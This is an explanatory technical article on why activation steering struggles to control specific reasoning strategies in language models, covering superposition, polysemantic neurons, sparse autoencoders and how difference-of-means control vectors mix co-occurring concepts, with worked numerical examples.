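# Why entangled concepts in hidden states make reasoning strategies hard to steer

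## Reasoning strategies and how a hidden state is steered

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal state while it generates text. It requires neither retraining nor a new prompt. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful or less likely to flatter, and more recently to influence how they reason, such as whether they check a result or go back to correct a mistake.

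Such detailed control has proved difficult. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, attribute the difficulty to "conceptual entanglement", meaning that the model's internal states, and the vectors researchers derive from them, mix several concepts. Some researchers disagree, partly because "entanglement" has several meanings.

### Reasoning models and their strategies

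A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reaching correct answers rather than teaching it to follow examples of reasoning that people had selected. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later revision covers R1, reports that the rewards for a first version of the model came only from fixed rules that scored the answer's correctness and the response's format. Habits such as checking a result or pausing to reconsider appeared during that training, although nobody had asked for them.

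DeepSeek then distilled R1 by training smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to reproduce R1's reasoning. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, compared five of these distilled models with five ordinary ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models averaged 27.6 sentences per response, compared with 14.4 for the ordinary models, and a larger share of their sentences expressed uncertainty or abandoned an approach.

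Fang and colleagues call such recognisable moves reasoning strategies, and chose five that are frequent and that earlier work had studied. The table gives their definitions and, for each, an invented line on one small problem: pens come in packs of three, a pack costs £2, and somebody needs 12 pens. (The answer is £8.)

| Strategy | Definition | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | Rephrasing the problem, clarifying its constraints, interpreting the given information | "The question asks for the cost of 12 pens, and the £2 is for a pack, not a pen." |
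| Procedural planning | Defining a sub-task or outlining a plan for what follows | "First I need the number of packs, then I multiply by the price." |
| Backtracking | Identifying a mistake in earlier reasoning and trying to correct it or return to a prior step | "Earlier I multiplied 12 by £2, which is wrong, so back to counting packs." |
| Multi-perspective verification | Verifying a conclusion by a different method or on specific cases | "Another way: £8 buys four packs, and four packs hold 12 pens." |
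| Hypothesis reasoning | Making an assumption or posing a "what if" to explore or test something | "Suppose the shop sold single pens at the same rate; 12 would still cost £8." |

Other papers categorize reasoning differently. Venhoff and colleagues sort sentences into six categories, including deduction, adding knowledge and testing examples. Only backtracking has the same name in both lists, and even its definition differs, since Venhoff and colleagues count any switch to an alternative approach, whether or not the model has found a mistake. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower measure, the probability that the next word after a proposed answer is one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". A result about backtracking in one of these papers may therefore not hold under another's definition.

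### From tokens to word scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one new token at a time from everything written so far. Each token starts as a vector and passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this as a running sum in which each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The vector after any layer therefore equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers up to that point. This vector is the hidden state, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream and many papers call an activation. It has 4,096 entries in the 8-billion-parameter distilled model that Fang and colleagues steered.

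A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and the MLP works on each token separately. Strictly speaking, the neurons are the units of the MLP, and a layer typically has four times as many of them as the hidden state has entries. Those entries are often called neurons too, but "coordinates" is a better name. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole space of hidden states and rotated the model's matrices to match, the model would behave exactly the same. A single coordinate therefore need not mean anything by itself.

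Researchers instead look for a direction, a vector in the space of hidden states that stands for a concept. For example, suppose a hidden state has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) stands for backtracking. Their dot product, written h · d, is the sum of the products of matching entries, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because d has length 1, the dot product measures how far h extends along d. When two directions both have length 1, their dot product equals their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

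The model also uses dot products to pick its next token. After the last layer, it multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the hidden state with each column is that token's logit, or raw score, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A hidden state that points along the column for "Wait" therefore makes "Wait" a likely next token.

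Researchers also use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to hidden states from earlier layers to show which words those states already make likely. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, and that its output is hard to interpret even where it seems to work, because a model may represent the same feature differently at different layers.

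### Adding the vector

If x is the hidden state of the current token after some chosen layer, and v is the control vector, the steered hidden state is

x′ = x + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength. The model continues its computation from x′ in place of x. A negative α subtracts the vector, which should make the behaviour rarer. Most steering methods take this simple form, as Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *RealControlBench*, with α as the single setting for strength. In the two-entry example, adding 3d to h gives (3.8, 3.4), and the readout for backtracking rises from 2 to 5.

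The equation does not determine v. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means, which is the average hidden state on examples with the behaviour minus the average on comparison examples. Fang and colleagues take it from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each hidden state down into a few components.

The equation also doesn't specify where to add the vector or for how long. Fang and colleagues add it after the last layer, at every token, for 512 tokens. That is a small part of a typical trace, since the models' reasoning on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, runs to about 15,000 tokens. Venhoff and colleagues add it in the middle of the model, after layer 12 for the same Llama-based distilled model. After a middle layer, all the remaining layers still process the altered state, but after the last layer only the unembedding is left. Adding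 the vector there changes each token's logit by α times the dot product of v with that token's unembedding column (leaving aside a rescaling step just before the multiplication). It can then affect later reasoning only through the tokens the model picks.

Steering has no visible effect when α is too small and makes the model repeat itself when α is too large. To choose α, Fang and colleagues start at 15 for each sample in a validation set, lower it by one until the repetition stops, and then use the average over the samples. Cheng and colleagues also found that large values degrade the text, which then typically reaches the length limit without giving an answer. They lowered α to 0.1 for steering from the first token onwards. The values 15 and 0.1 are not directly comparable, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. Venhoff and colleagues partly avoid this problem by rescaling every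 control vector to the average length of the hidden states at that layer.

### Coarse and fine-grained control

Much of the work on steering reasoning tries to control how much a model reasons. Reasoning models often continue for longer than a problem requires, and *VERS* (2026), itself a steering method, cites earlier attempts to shorten the reasoning by steering. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) mentions one method that elicits long reasoning and another that balances too much reasoning against too little. This coarse control can work reasonably well. Cheng and colleagues steered three 32-billion-parameter models from intermediate answers onwards, and could shorten the remaining text by 1,323 tokens on average or lengthen it by 2,511, depending on the sign of α. Steering from the first token made responses 8.4 to 20.0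 per cent shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

Fine-grained control means choosing which strategy comes next. This is useful because a model that reasons for longer often repeats itself. In 84 to 89 per cent of the traces that Cheng and colleagues collected, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it five to nine times on average. Such repetition does not help if the answer is wrong. Somebody who misreads £2 as the price of a single pen will get £24 for twelve pens, and can confirm it by adding up twelve twos. Rereading the question would help. Fang and colleagues motivate their method with a case like this, in which a model misreads the problem and keeps checking its answer against that misreading, and outside guidance sends it back to the problem statement.

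Fang and colleagues report that models often fail to follow prompts asking them to use a particular reasoning strategy, especially when the reasoning is already long. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that many reasoning behaviours are hard to control by prompt. Successful steering directly changes the model's next step. In a geometry problem that Fang and colleagues give as an example, the unsteered model kept recalculating an area, while the same model steered with the vector for multi-perspective verification wrote "Let me think about another approach" and tried a different formula.

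Cai and colleagues tested existing steering methods on a range of targets, including reasoning length, and found that the methods often fail to produce the intended behaviour consistently and can substantially damage task performance. Selecting a reasoning strategy is a more demanding aim, so it is worth knowing why these methods fail.

### Three meanings of entanglement

Fang and colleagues attribute entanglement to both the model's hidden states and the control vectors used to steer it. In the abstract, they write that existing methods struggle with fine-grained strategies "due to conceptual entanglement in LRMs' hidden states" (LRM stands for large reasoning model). In the introduction, they describe control vectors as "prone to concept entanglement", because examples that differ in only one strategy are hard to find, and the vector picks up whatever else differs. These are separate claims,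 since researchers construct the control vectors and can construct an entangled one even if the model keeps its concepts apart. Neither claim is about what the steered model writes, so it is useful to have three terms.

A model has a shared representation when it represents several concepts with the same neurons or overlapping directions. An extreme version is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. When two directions overlap, steering along one also changes the readout for the other. In the two-entry example, let f = (1, 0) stand for hypothesis reasoning. Its dot product with the backtracking direction d is 0.6, so adding 3d also raises the readout for hypothesis reasoning from 2 to 3.8. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive an upper bound on how much an intervention on one feature disturbs the output,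 and the bound shrinks as the directions get closer to orthogonal.

Two directions can share coordinates without overlapping. If e = (0.8, −0.6) stands for planning, then d and e both use both coordinates, but their dot product is 0, so adding any amount of d leaves the readout for planning at 1. Establishing a harmful shared representation therefore requires estimating the directions themselves, not just finding a neuron that responds to two strategies.

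A mixed control vector contains the directions of several concepts, whether or not those directions overlap in the model. For example, d and e do not interfere with each other, but if the passages a researcher collects for backtracking also contain more planning than the comparison passages, the resulting vector may be d + 0.5e. Adding it at strength 3 then raises the readout for planning by 1.5. This problem comes from the examples, and *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a related one, in which researchers who detect a behaviour by keywords also collect passages where it is not really present, and these dilute the vector. Even a vector equal to d disturbs hypothesis reasoning, because d overlaps with f.

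Comparing control vectors with one another cannot fully separate these two explanations. Venhoff and colleagues found low cosine similarity between the vectors for most of their behaviours and concluded that the behaviours have largely distinct directions, which counts against a strong version of the entanglement claim. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking were an exception, with a moderate positive similarity. That similarity could arise because the model represents the two behaviours alike, or because its expressions of doubt so often come just before a change of approach that the examples for one behaviour contain the other.

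An off-target effect is a change in a behaviour other than the one the researcher meant to steer. Detecting it requires measuring other behaviours in the output with and without steering. Overlap between directions can produce such an effect but is not necessary for it. Cheng and colleagues built one vector from the models' stated confidence in their answers and another, meant to control backtracking, from the contrast between final and intermediate answers. The confidence vector changed the probability of a backtracking word about as much as the backtracking vector did, although their cosine similarity averaged only 0.028. The backtracking vector largely failed to change stated confidence. Overlap is symmetric, so it would not by itself explain this one-sided effect. A more likely explanation is that later layers use confidence to determine whether to continue reasoning.

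A mixed vector can also leave the other behaviours unchanged, for instance when its unwanted part raises the scores of some words without making any of them the top choice. Researchers will also miss off-target effects if they don't look for them. Fang and colleagues' main measure, control effectiveness, is the share of test cases in which judges find more of the target strategy with steering than without. A vector that doubled both backtracking and planning would get a perfect score, even if only one was the target.

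## Why one neuron serves several concepts

Fang and colleagues' claim about hidden states builds on an older observation that texts activating the same neuron in a language model often have little in common. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to only one concept monosemantic. If the neurons that are active during backtracking also serve verification, steering one without the other would be impossible under certain conditions, but polysemantic neurons alone don't make it impossible.

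### Why concepts and neurons come apart

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a model represents each concept as a direction. A hidden state is then the sum of the directions of all the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength. Under this assumption, a neuron might respond to several concepts for two reasons.

One reason a neuron serves several concepts is that the directions representing concepts don't line up with the axes, which correspond to individual neurons. The hidden state's axes are arbitrary, so nothing favours a match there. But the MLP applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with those neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. Many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, do match a recognisable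 concept such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

The other reason is superposition. A space with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, each concept cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic.

Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, but mismatched axes would too, so finding such neurons doesn't prove superposition. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also cites work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident, from noise or from a training penalty that favours sparse activity. The cause matters for steering because, if the neuron axes merely fail to match the concept directions, those directions may still be perfectly separate, and a researcher who finds them can steer each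 concept alone.

### What the toy model showed

Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to show where every concept ended up. The input is a list s of numbers, one for the strength of each concept. Each number is 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, h, and then has to rebuild the original from h alone:

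h = Ws

r = ReLU(Wᵀh + c)

Each column of W is the direction the network learned for one concept. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each direction. The network then adds a constant from c to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Training reduces the squared difference between s and the rebuilt list r, and weights errors on important concepts more heavily.

With five concepts and two dimensions, the number of concepts the network stored depended on the sparsity. When all the concepts were always present, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four concepts, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

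Suppose two concepts share a single dimension, with directions 1 and −1, and c is 0. If only the first concept is present, at strength 0.7, then h is 0.7 and the two dot products are 0.7 and −0.7. ReLU turns the second into 0, so the network rebuilds the input perfectly. If both are present at 0.7, they cancel out and the network loses both. At 90 per cent sparsity, exactly one of the two is present in 18 per cent of inputs and both are present in only 1 per cent, so sharing the dimension is worthwhile. This requires ReLU, and a version of the network without it never stored more concepts than it had dimensions, however sparse the concepts were.

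The regular pentagon needs a further correction because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, so each concept raises the readouts of its two neighbours. The network can remove this interference by making c negative. But it learns a value of c that suits the strengths in training, which never exceed 1 here, and steering can use larger ones. Adding one of the five directions at strength 3 would raise each neighbour's readout by 0.93, and a c of −0.31 would remove only a third of that.

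Larger networks, with 20 concepts in 5 dimensions and 80 concepts in 20 dimensions, behaved similarly. As sparsity increased, the less important concepts went into superposition before the most important ones.

The implications for reasoning strategies are debatable. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, rare concepts are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may require cleaner directions. By that logic, a reasoning model should represent frequent strategies such as backtracking and planning more cleanly than most other concepts. But a strategy that is frequent in a reasoning trace may still be absent at most tokens, and the model has to represent many other concepts too.

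Fang and colleagues cite Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work when they say that control vectors are prone to entanglement. But the toy model in that work contains no control vectors, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The model makes it plausible that concepts share a representation, but it doesn't show whether a vector computed from examples of reasoning picks up several strategies.

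### Three concepts in two dimensions

The effect on steering is easiest to see in a case small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts, with these directions of length 1 (they replace the ones used in earlier examples):

- backtracking, b = (0.8, 0.6)
- uncertainty, u = (0, 1)
- verification, v = (0.8, −0.6)

The table shows how four different changes to the neurons affect the readout for each concept.

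| Change | Backtracking | Uncertainty | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise neuron 1 by 1, i.e. add (1, 0) | +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Raise neuron 2 by 1, i.e. add (0, 1) | +0.6 | +1 | −0.6 |
| Add b = (0.8, 0.6) | +1 | +0.6 | +0.28 |
| Add (0.6, 0.8) | +0.96 | +0.8 | 0 |

Turning up neuron 1 because it is active during backtracking increases verification exactly as much as backtracking. Neuron 2 lines up perfectly with the uncertainty direction, but it is still polysemantic because the backtracking and verification directions also have components along it. Adding b works better than turning up either neuron, though it also raises uncertainty by 0.6 and verification by 0.28. The vector in the last row does not change verification, but it raises uncertainty even more than b does.

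No steering vector can change backtracking without also changing uncertainty or verification. To leave uncertainty unchanged, the vector's second entry must be 0. To leave verification unchanged as well, its first entry must then also be 0, and adding a vector of zeros doesn't change backtracking either.

This impossibility comes from having more concepts than dimensions, not from the overlap itself. With a third neuron, the three directions could still overlap, but some vector would change backtracking without changing the other two concepts, as long as b was not a combination of u and v. Similarly, with five strategies in a hidden state of 4,096 entries, some vector changes one strategy's readout and leaves the other four unchanged, unless that strategy's direction is a combination of the other four. However, finding that vector requires good estimates of all five directions, and the vector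 may still disturb concepts other than these five strategies.

Superposition makes hidden states harder to read as well as to steer. If uncertainty and verification are both present at strength 1 and backtracking is absent, the state is u + v = (0.8, 0.4). The readout is 0.4 for uncertainty, 0.4 for verification and 0.88 for backtracking, so backtracking has the highest readout even though it is absent. Such errors are rare only if the concepts seldom occur together. Sparse autoencoders, which Bricken and colleagues applied to language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), rely on the same sparsity to recover the three directions.

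### How much interference 4,096 dimensions allow

Two dimensions exaggerate the problem. Given two random directions of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, we can rotate the space until the first is (1, 0, …, 0). Their dot product is then the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's 4,096 entries add up to 1, and since the direction is random, each square is 1/4,096 on average. The typical size of the dot product is the square root of this, 1/64, or about 0.016.

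If backtracking and verification had unrelated directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, adding backtracking at strength 3 would typically change the readout for verification by about 0.05, compared with 0.84 in the two-dimensional example. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model can therefore represent far more than 4,096 concepts with little interference between any two.

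Small interferences add up. The sparse autoencoder that Fang and colleagues trained describes each hidden state with 50 directions out of 65,536. If 50 random directions were active at equal strength, their combined effect on the readout for another concept would typically be √50/64, or about 0.11 of that strength. A model would have to filter out this noise. But because the noise comes from 50 unrelated concepts, it would not systematically turn backtracking into verification.

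Strong mixing of two particular strategies therefore needs a cause other than superposition. Either the model represents related concepts with related directions, as it may do with uncertainty and backtracking, or the control vector itself mixes the two strategies.

A small overlap doesn't guarantee that steering one concept will leave others unaffected, either. Cheng and colleagues' confidence vector affected backtracking even though its overlap with the backtracking vector was close to chance level.

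All of this assumes that a concept has a single direction, which may be wrong. Elhage and colleagues discuss features with several dimensions in an appendix. The days of the week are a plausible example, because they form a cycle and a circle needs two dimensions. Some reasoning strategies might also need more than one dimension. Backtracking, for instance, involves both a decision to go back and a place to go back to. If a model represented these along different axes of a plane, a fixed control vector would always push towards the same combination, such as returning to the previous line, even when the mistake was in the first line. The steering would look imprecise even though no other strategy was mixed into the vector.

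### Steering single neurons and coordinates

Three papers report improvements from changing a small number of neurons or activation entries, which suggests that polysemantic neurons can still be useful as controls. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) changed at most 100 individual entries of a model's activations in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed 50 neurons in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scaled selected coordinates of the hidden state in *From Outcome to Representation*.

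| Study | What they change | How they choose it | What they try to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Entries of attention or MLP activations, by scaling | Entries that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, for good answers than for bad ones | Accuracy, toxicity, agreement with human preferences |
| Dong and colleagues | MLP neurons, by adding a constant | Neurons whose average has opposite signs in correct and incorrect reasoning | Accuracy |
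| Li and colleagues | Coordinates of the hidden state, by scaling | Estimated contribution to the final outcome over a whole trace | Accuracy, length of reasoning |

Feng and colleagues, much like Fang and colleagues, start from the idea that activations mix helpful, irrelevant and harmful components. They keep the existing coordinates and change fewer of them, rather than looking for new directions. They justify this by noting that when a layer multiplies an activation by a weight matrix, the result is a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by one entry of the activation. Raising a single entry therefore adds more of a single column, and different columns favour different output words.

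A test of the idea used Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The unsteered model answered 70.52 per cent correctly. Steering all 128 dimensions of one attention head raised this to 73.70 per cent with the better of two existing methods, while steering only dimension 84 of that head raised it to 74.53 per cent. Steering four helpful dimensions together raised accuracy further, but adding two harmful ones lowered it.

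This is good evidence that steering a whole activation can be wasteful, but weaker evidence that dimension 84 has a single meaning. On an example question whose answer was "yes", steering that dimension made "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. If the model tends to say "no" too often, this shift alone would improve its score without changing how it reasons. The architecture also doesn't single out dimension 84, because the axes of a head's output are as arbitrary as those of the hidden state.

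However, the choice of entries matters. Across five tests of common sense and arithmetic, Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) averaged 78.2 per cent without steering, 79.1 per cent when Feng and colleagues steered entries picked at random, and 84.0 per cent when they steered the entries they had selected.

Dong and colleagues worked with individual neurons. They had the model produce correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and averaged each neuron's activity over all the tokens in each solution. Of the neurons whose average changed sign between correct and incorrect solutions, they kept the 50 with the largest difference, about 0.03 per cent of the total. Their method steers only when a separate classifier predicts from the prompt that the model will fail.

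Steering raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 47.8 to 60.9 per cent on problems from AIME 2024, and from 40.9 to 54.5 per cent on problems from AIME 2025. The two test sets contained only 23 and 22 problems, so each gain amounts to three problems. Steering randomly chosen neurons lowered the score by three problems on each set, which suggests that the choice of neurons matters, but also that changes of this size are easy to produce. On a larger set of 150 AIME problems, the method raised the score by eight problems. When Dong and colleagues used the official sampling settings for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged four runs, the improvement was only about one percentage point each on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

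Small test sets also make the results of Li and colleagues harder to interpret. They treat the final outcome as a reward, estimate how much each coordinate contributed to it at every step, and multiply the top-ranked coordinates by a constant. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, this doubled accuracy on AIME from 10 to 20 per cent. But choosing coordinates by the size of their activation also gave 20 per cent, and choosing them at random gave 16.7. The method had a clearer advantage on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where it raised accuracy from 24.8 to 33.3 per cent, compared with 26.8 for random coordinates.

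Li and colleagues also compared coordinates with the features of a sparse autoencoder, ranked by the same method. The features scored 35.4 per cent on GPQA, two points more than the coordinates, but the two differed by only 0.15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At least in this model, then, selecting coordinates gave most of the gain without any disentangling. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), the features had a clearer advantage on AIME, 20.0 per cent against 13.3, though that is again a difference of a few problems. On GPQA with the Qwen model, an ordinary control vector scored 28.8 per cent, less than the selected coordinates, but it came from a crude contrast between worked reasoning and strings of random letters.

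None of the three papers shows control over a named strategy. Li and colleagues come closest, with coarse control over answer length. They used length instead of correctness as the reward and scaled the top 1 per cent of coordinates in a distilled R1 model. Its answers became gradually shorter, and they report no loss of accuracy. Dong and colleagues describe a geometry problem in which the steered model checked a constraint that the unsteered model had overlooked, and they suggest that their vector encodes something like "constraint satisfaction". They did not count how often the model made such checks across its traces, so this interpretation rests on one example.

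The results are compatible with polysemantic neurons, because a neuron can improve accuracy even if it affects several strategies at once. In the two-dimensional example, raising neuron 1 promotes backtracking and verification equally. If both help the model catch its mistakes, its accuracy will go up, and a researcher who measures only accuracy will conclude that neuron 1 is an excellent control, even though it can't be used to promote backtracking without verification.

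Researchers could test directly how single coordinates affect strategies. Li and colleagues note that their reward could be extended to behaviours such as reflection, so researchers could reward the number of times a model backtracks, rank the coordinates by that reward and scale the best ones. They would also need to count verification and planning in the same traces, because neuron 1 would pass a test that counted only backtracking.

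## How a contrast between examples yields a mixed control vector

Even if superposition alone is unlikely to mix backtracking with verification, the way researchers compute the control vector may mix them. A difference of means picks up every concept that is more active in one set of examples than in the other, and reasoning strategies rarely occur alone.

### What remains after the subtraction

Assume again that a hidden state is a sum of concept directions. If dᵢ is the direction of concept i, aᵢ is its strength at a given token, and h₀ is a part common to all hidden states, then

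h = h₀ + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The average hidden state over the positive examples therefore contains each direction multiplied by its concept's average strength there, and the same holds for the comparison examples. Subtracting the second average from the first removes h₀ and leaves

v = (p₁ − q₁)d₁ + (p₂ − q₂)d₂ + …

where pᵢ is the average strength of concept i in the positive examples and qᵢ is its average strength in the comparison examples. A concept that is equally active in both sets cancels out. If both consist of mathematics in English, for instance, neither "mathematics" nor "English" enters the vector. A concept that is less active in the positive examples gets a negative weight, so steering suppresses it. The target concept gets its weight by the same rule as all the others.

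Suppose a researcher has 1,000 passages of reasoning, and the model backtracks in 100 of them. It is uncertain in 70 of those 100 passages and in 180 of the other 900. Each concept has strength 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere. The researcher subtracts the average over the whole dataset from the average over the backtracking passages, which gives these weights:

- backtracking: 1 − 0.1 = 0.9
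- uncertainty: 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45

The control vector is therefore 0.9b + 0.45u, where b and u are the directions for backtracking and uncertainty. If b and u are orthogonal and have length 1, the squared length of the control vector is 0.81 + 0.2025 = 1.0125, and a fifth of that comes from uncertainty. Adding the vector raises the readout for uncertainty half as much as it raises the readout for backtracking, even though the model in this example has no shared representation of the two concepts.

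The whole dataset used for comparison includes the backtracking passages, but this doesn't affect the direction of the vector. Comparing with only the other 900 passages would give b + 0.5u, which is just slightly longer.

The target concept is present in every positive example, so no other concept of the same strength can get a larger weight. This helps explain why such vectors often work. But many concepts with small weights can together contribute more than the target. Ten other concepts with weights of 0.3 would add 0.9 to the vector's squared length, compared with 0.81 from backtracking.

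Collecting more data does not remove the unwanted part. Chance would typically move the weight on uncertainty away from 0.45 by about 0.04 with 1,000 passages and by only 0.004 with 100,000, so the researcher would get a more precise estimate of the same mixed vector.

More data can still improve steering, because it reduces noise. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) towards 50 behaviours unrelated to reasoning strategies, such as personality traits, deception and the impersonation of public figures. Vectors computed from more examples worked better and could be applied more strongly, even though the difference between the two averages became smaller. This would be expected if the extra data averages out noise, since noise makes a vector longer. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the gap between positive and negative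 examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). A large gap also doesn't show that a vector isolates the intended concept, because every unwanted concept adds to the gap.

### Why matched pairs are hard to write

The unwanted part disappears if the comparison examples contain as much of it as the positive ones. In the example above, the researcher could compare the 100 backtracking passages with 100 others, of which 70 are uncertain and 30 are not. The weight on uncertainty would then be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and the vector would be b alone.

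This works only for concepts the researcher has thought of and can label. A matched pair, meaning two passages that differ only in the target strategy, would also cancel concepts nobody has thought of.

Approximate pairs are easy to get when the model does what a prompt asks. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encouraged it and five that encouraged its opposite or something neutral. They combined every prompt with the same 20 questions, so the subject of the questions cancelled out. But reasoning models often ignore prompts that ask for a particular strategy, so this method is less useful for backtracking or verification.

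Writing the pairs by hand is difficult too. Suppose the model is solving the problem with the 12 pens and has just written "12 × £2 = £24". A continuation that backtracks might be "That's wrong, £2 buys a whole pack, so back to counting packs." One without backtracking might be "So the pens cost £24." The two continuations differ in backtracking, but also in whether the model has detected a mistake, how confident it is, whether it is likely to reach the right answer, and whether it is about to stop.

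A researcher could keep the doubt in the comparison example by writing "That may be wrong, but I'll carry on with £24." But models rarely write such sentences, so the hidden states might differ simply because the text is odd. No pair of examples can separate backtracking from noticing a mistake, because Fang and colleagues count noticing the mistake as part of backtracking.

### Labelling the model's own reasoning

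Venhoff and colleagues labelled models' own responses instead of writing pairs. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 500 tasks in 10 categories, ranging from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and collected responses of up to 1,000 tokens from distilled R1 models. GPT-4o then split each response into parts and gave each part one of their six labels, with instructions to divide any sentence that showed more than one behaviour.

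For each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states over the labelled parts, using up to ten tokens from each. They included the token just before each part, because the behaviour may already be determined at that point. They then subtracted the average over the full dataset, as in the frequency example.

Venhoff and colleagues chose the layer by attribution patching, which estimates how much a change to a hidden state would alter the model's output. It multiplies the change by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each entry of the hidden state, and so avoids running the model again for every change. They computed a candidate vector at every layer, estimated how much adding it would shift the probabilities of the next token, and picked the layer with the largest effect. They left out early layers where the vectors mostly resembled the embeddings of particular tokens.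 A large effect doesn't show that a vector is unmixed, since an unwanted part that changes the next token also raises the estimated effect.

They steered four behaviours (backtracking, uncertainty, example testing and adding knowledge) in three distilled models and tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed its behaviour, and subtracting it reduced that share. They describe these effects as consistent across models but give their sizes only in a chart.

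One example asks for the probability of drawing exactly two hearts when dealing three cards. With the knowledge vector added, the 14-billion-parameter model recalled the hypergeometric distribution and wrote out its formula. With the vector subtracted, it gave a short outline that drew on less knowledge. But the outline also had none of the hesitation in the unsteered response, and it put the number of non-hearts at 27 instead of 39. The vector may therefore have contained more than knowledge, although a single response can't establish that.

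Venhoff and colleagues conclude that steering vectors control reasoning behaviours reliably. They take their steering experiments to show that uncertainty and backtracking are fundamentally different mechanisms, even though the vectors for the two are moderately similar.

The results show that difference-of-means vectors can change the behaviours they target, but are weaker evidence that each vector represents only its target behaviour. A mixed vector such as 0.9b + 0.45u would also increase backtracking when added and reduce it when subtracted. Showing that backtracking and uncertainty respond separately would require steering one and measuring the other.

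Similarity between the two vectors doesn't show that the underlying directions are similar either, because co-occurrence alone can produce at least a moderate similarity. In the frequency example, 250 of the 1,000 passages are uncertain, and the model backtracks in 70 of those. The vector for uncertainty is therefore 0.75u + 0.18b, and its cosine similarity with the backtracking vector is 0.64, even though b and u are orthogonal.

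The low similarity between most of the other vectors is also less informative than it looks. Each vector is the difference between one behaviour's average and the average of the whole dataset. If the labels cover all the text, these differences sum to zero when weighted by how common each behaviour is, so each vector must point away from the others on average, whatever the underlying directions are. The labels don't cover the text exactly, so this holds only approximately here, but it makes some low similarities unsurprising.

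Whether the uncertainty in a backtracking vector is a defect depends on the researcher's goal. If doubt normally leads the model to backtrack, a vector that adds doubt may effectively increase backtracking. But it is a poor way to make the model correct a definite mistake, because it also makes the model hesitate over correct steps.

### How labelling errors add to the mixture

Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes found a behaviour where there was none and sometimes missed one. Fang and colleagues object to the method, arguing that individual steps are hard to label accurately. The same 1,000 passages show that the damage depends on which ones the labeller gets wrong.

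| Passages labelled as backtracking | Weight on backtracking | Weight on uncertainty | Uncertainty's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct 100 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 20% |
| The correct 100 and 25 others picked at random | 0.7 | 0.35 | 20% |
| The correct 100 and 25 others that are all uncertain | 0.7 | 0.51 | 35% |
| Only 80, missing 20 in which the model is confident | 0.9 | 0.625 | 33% |

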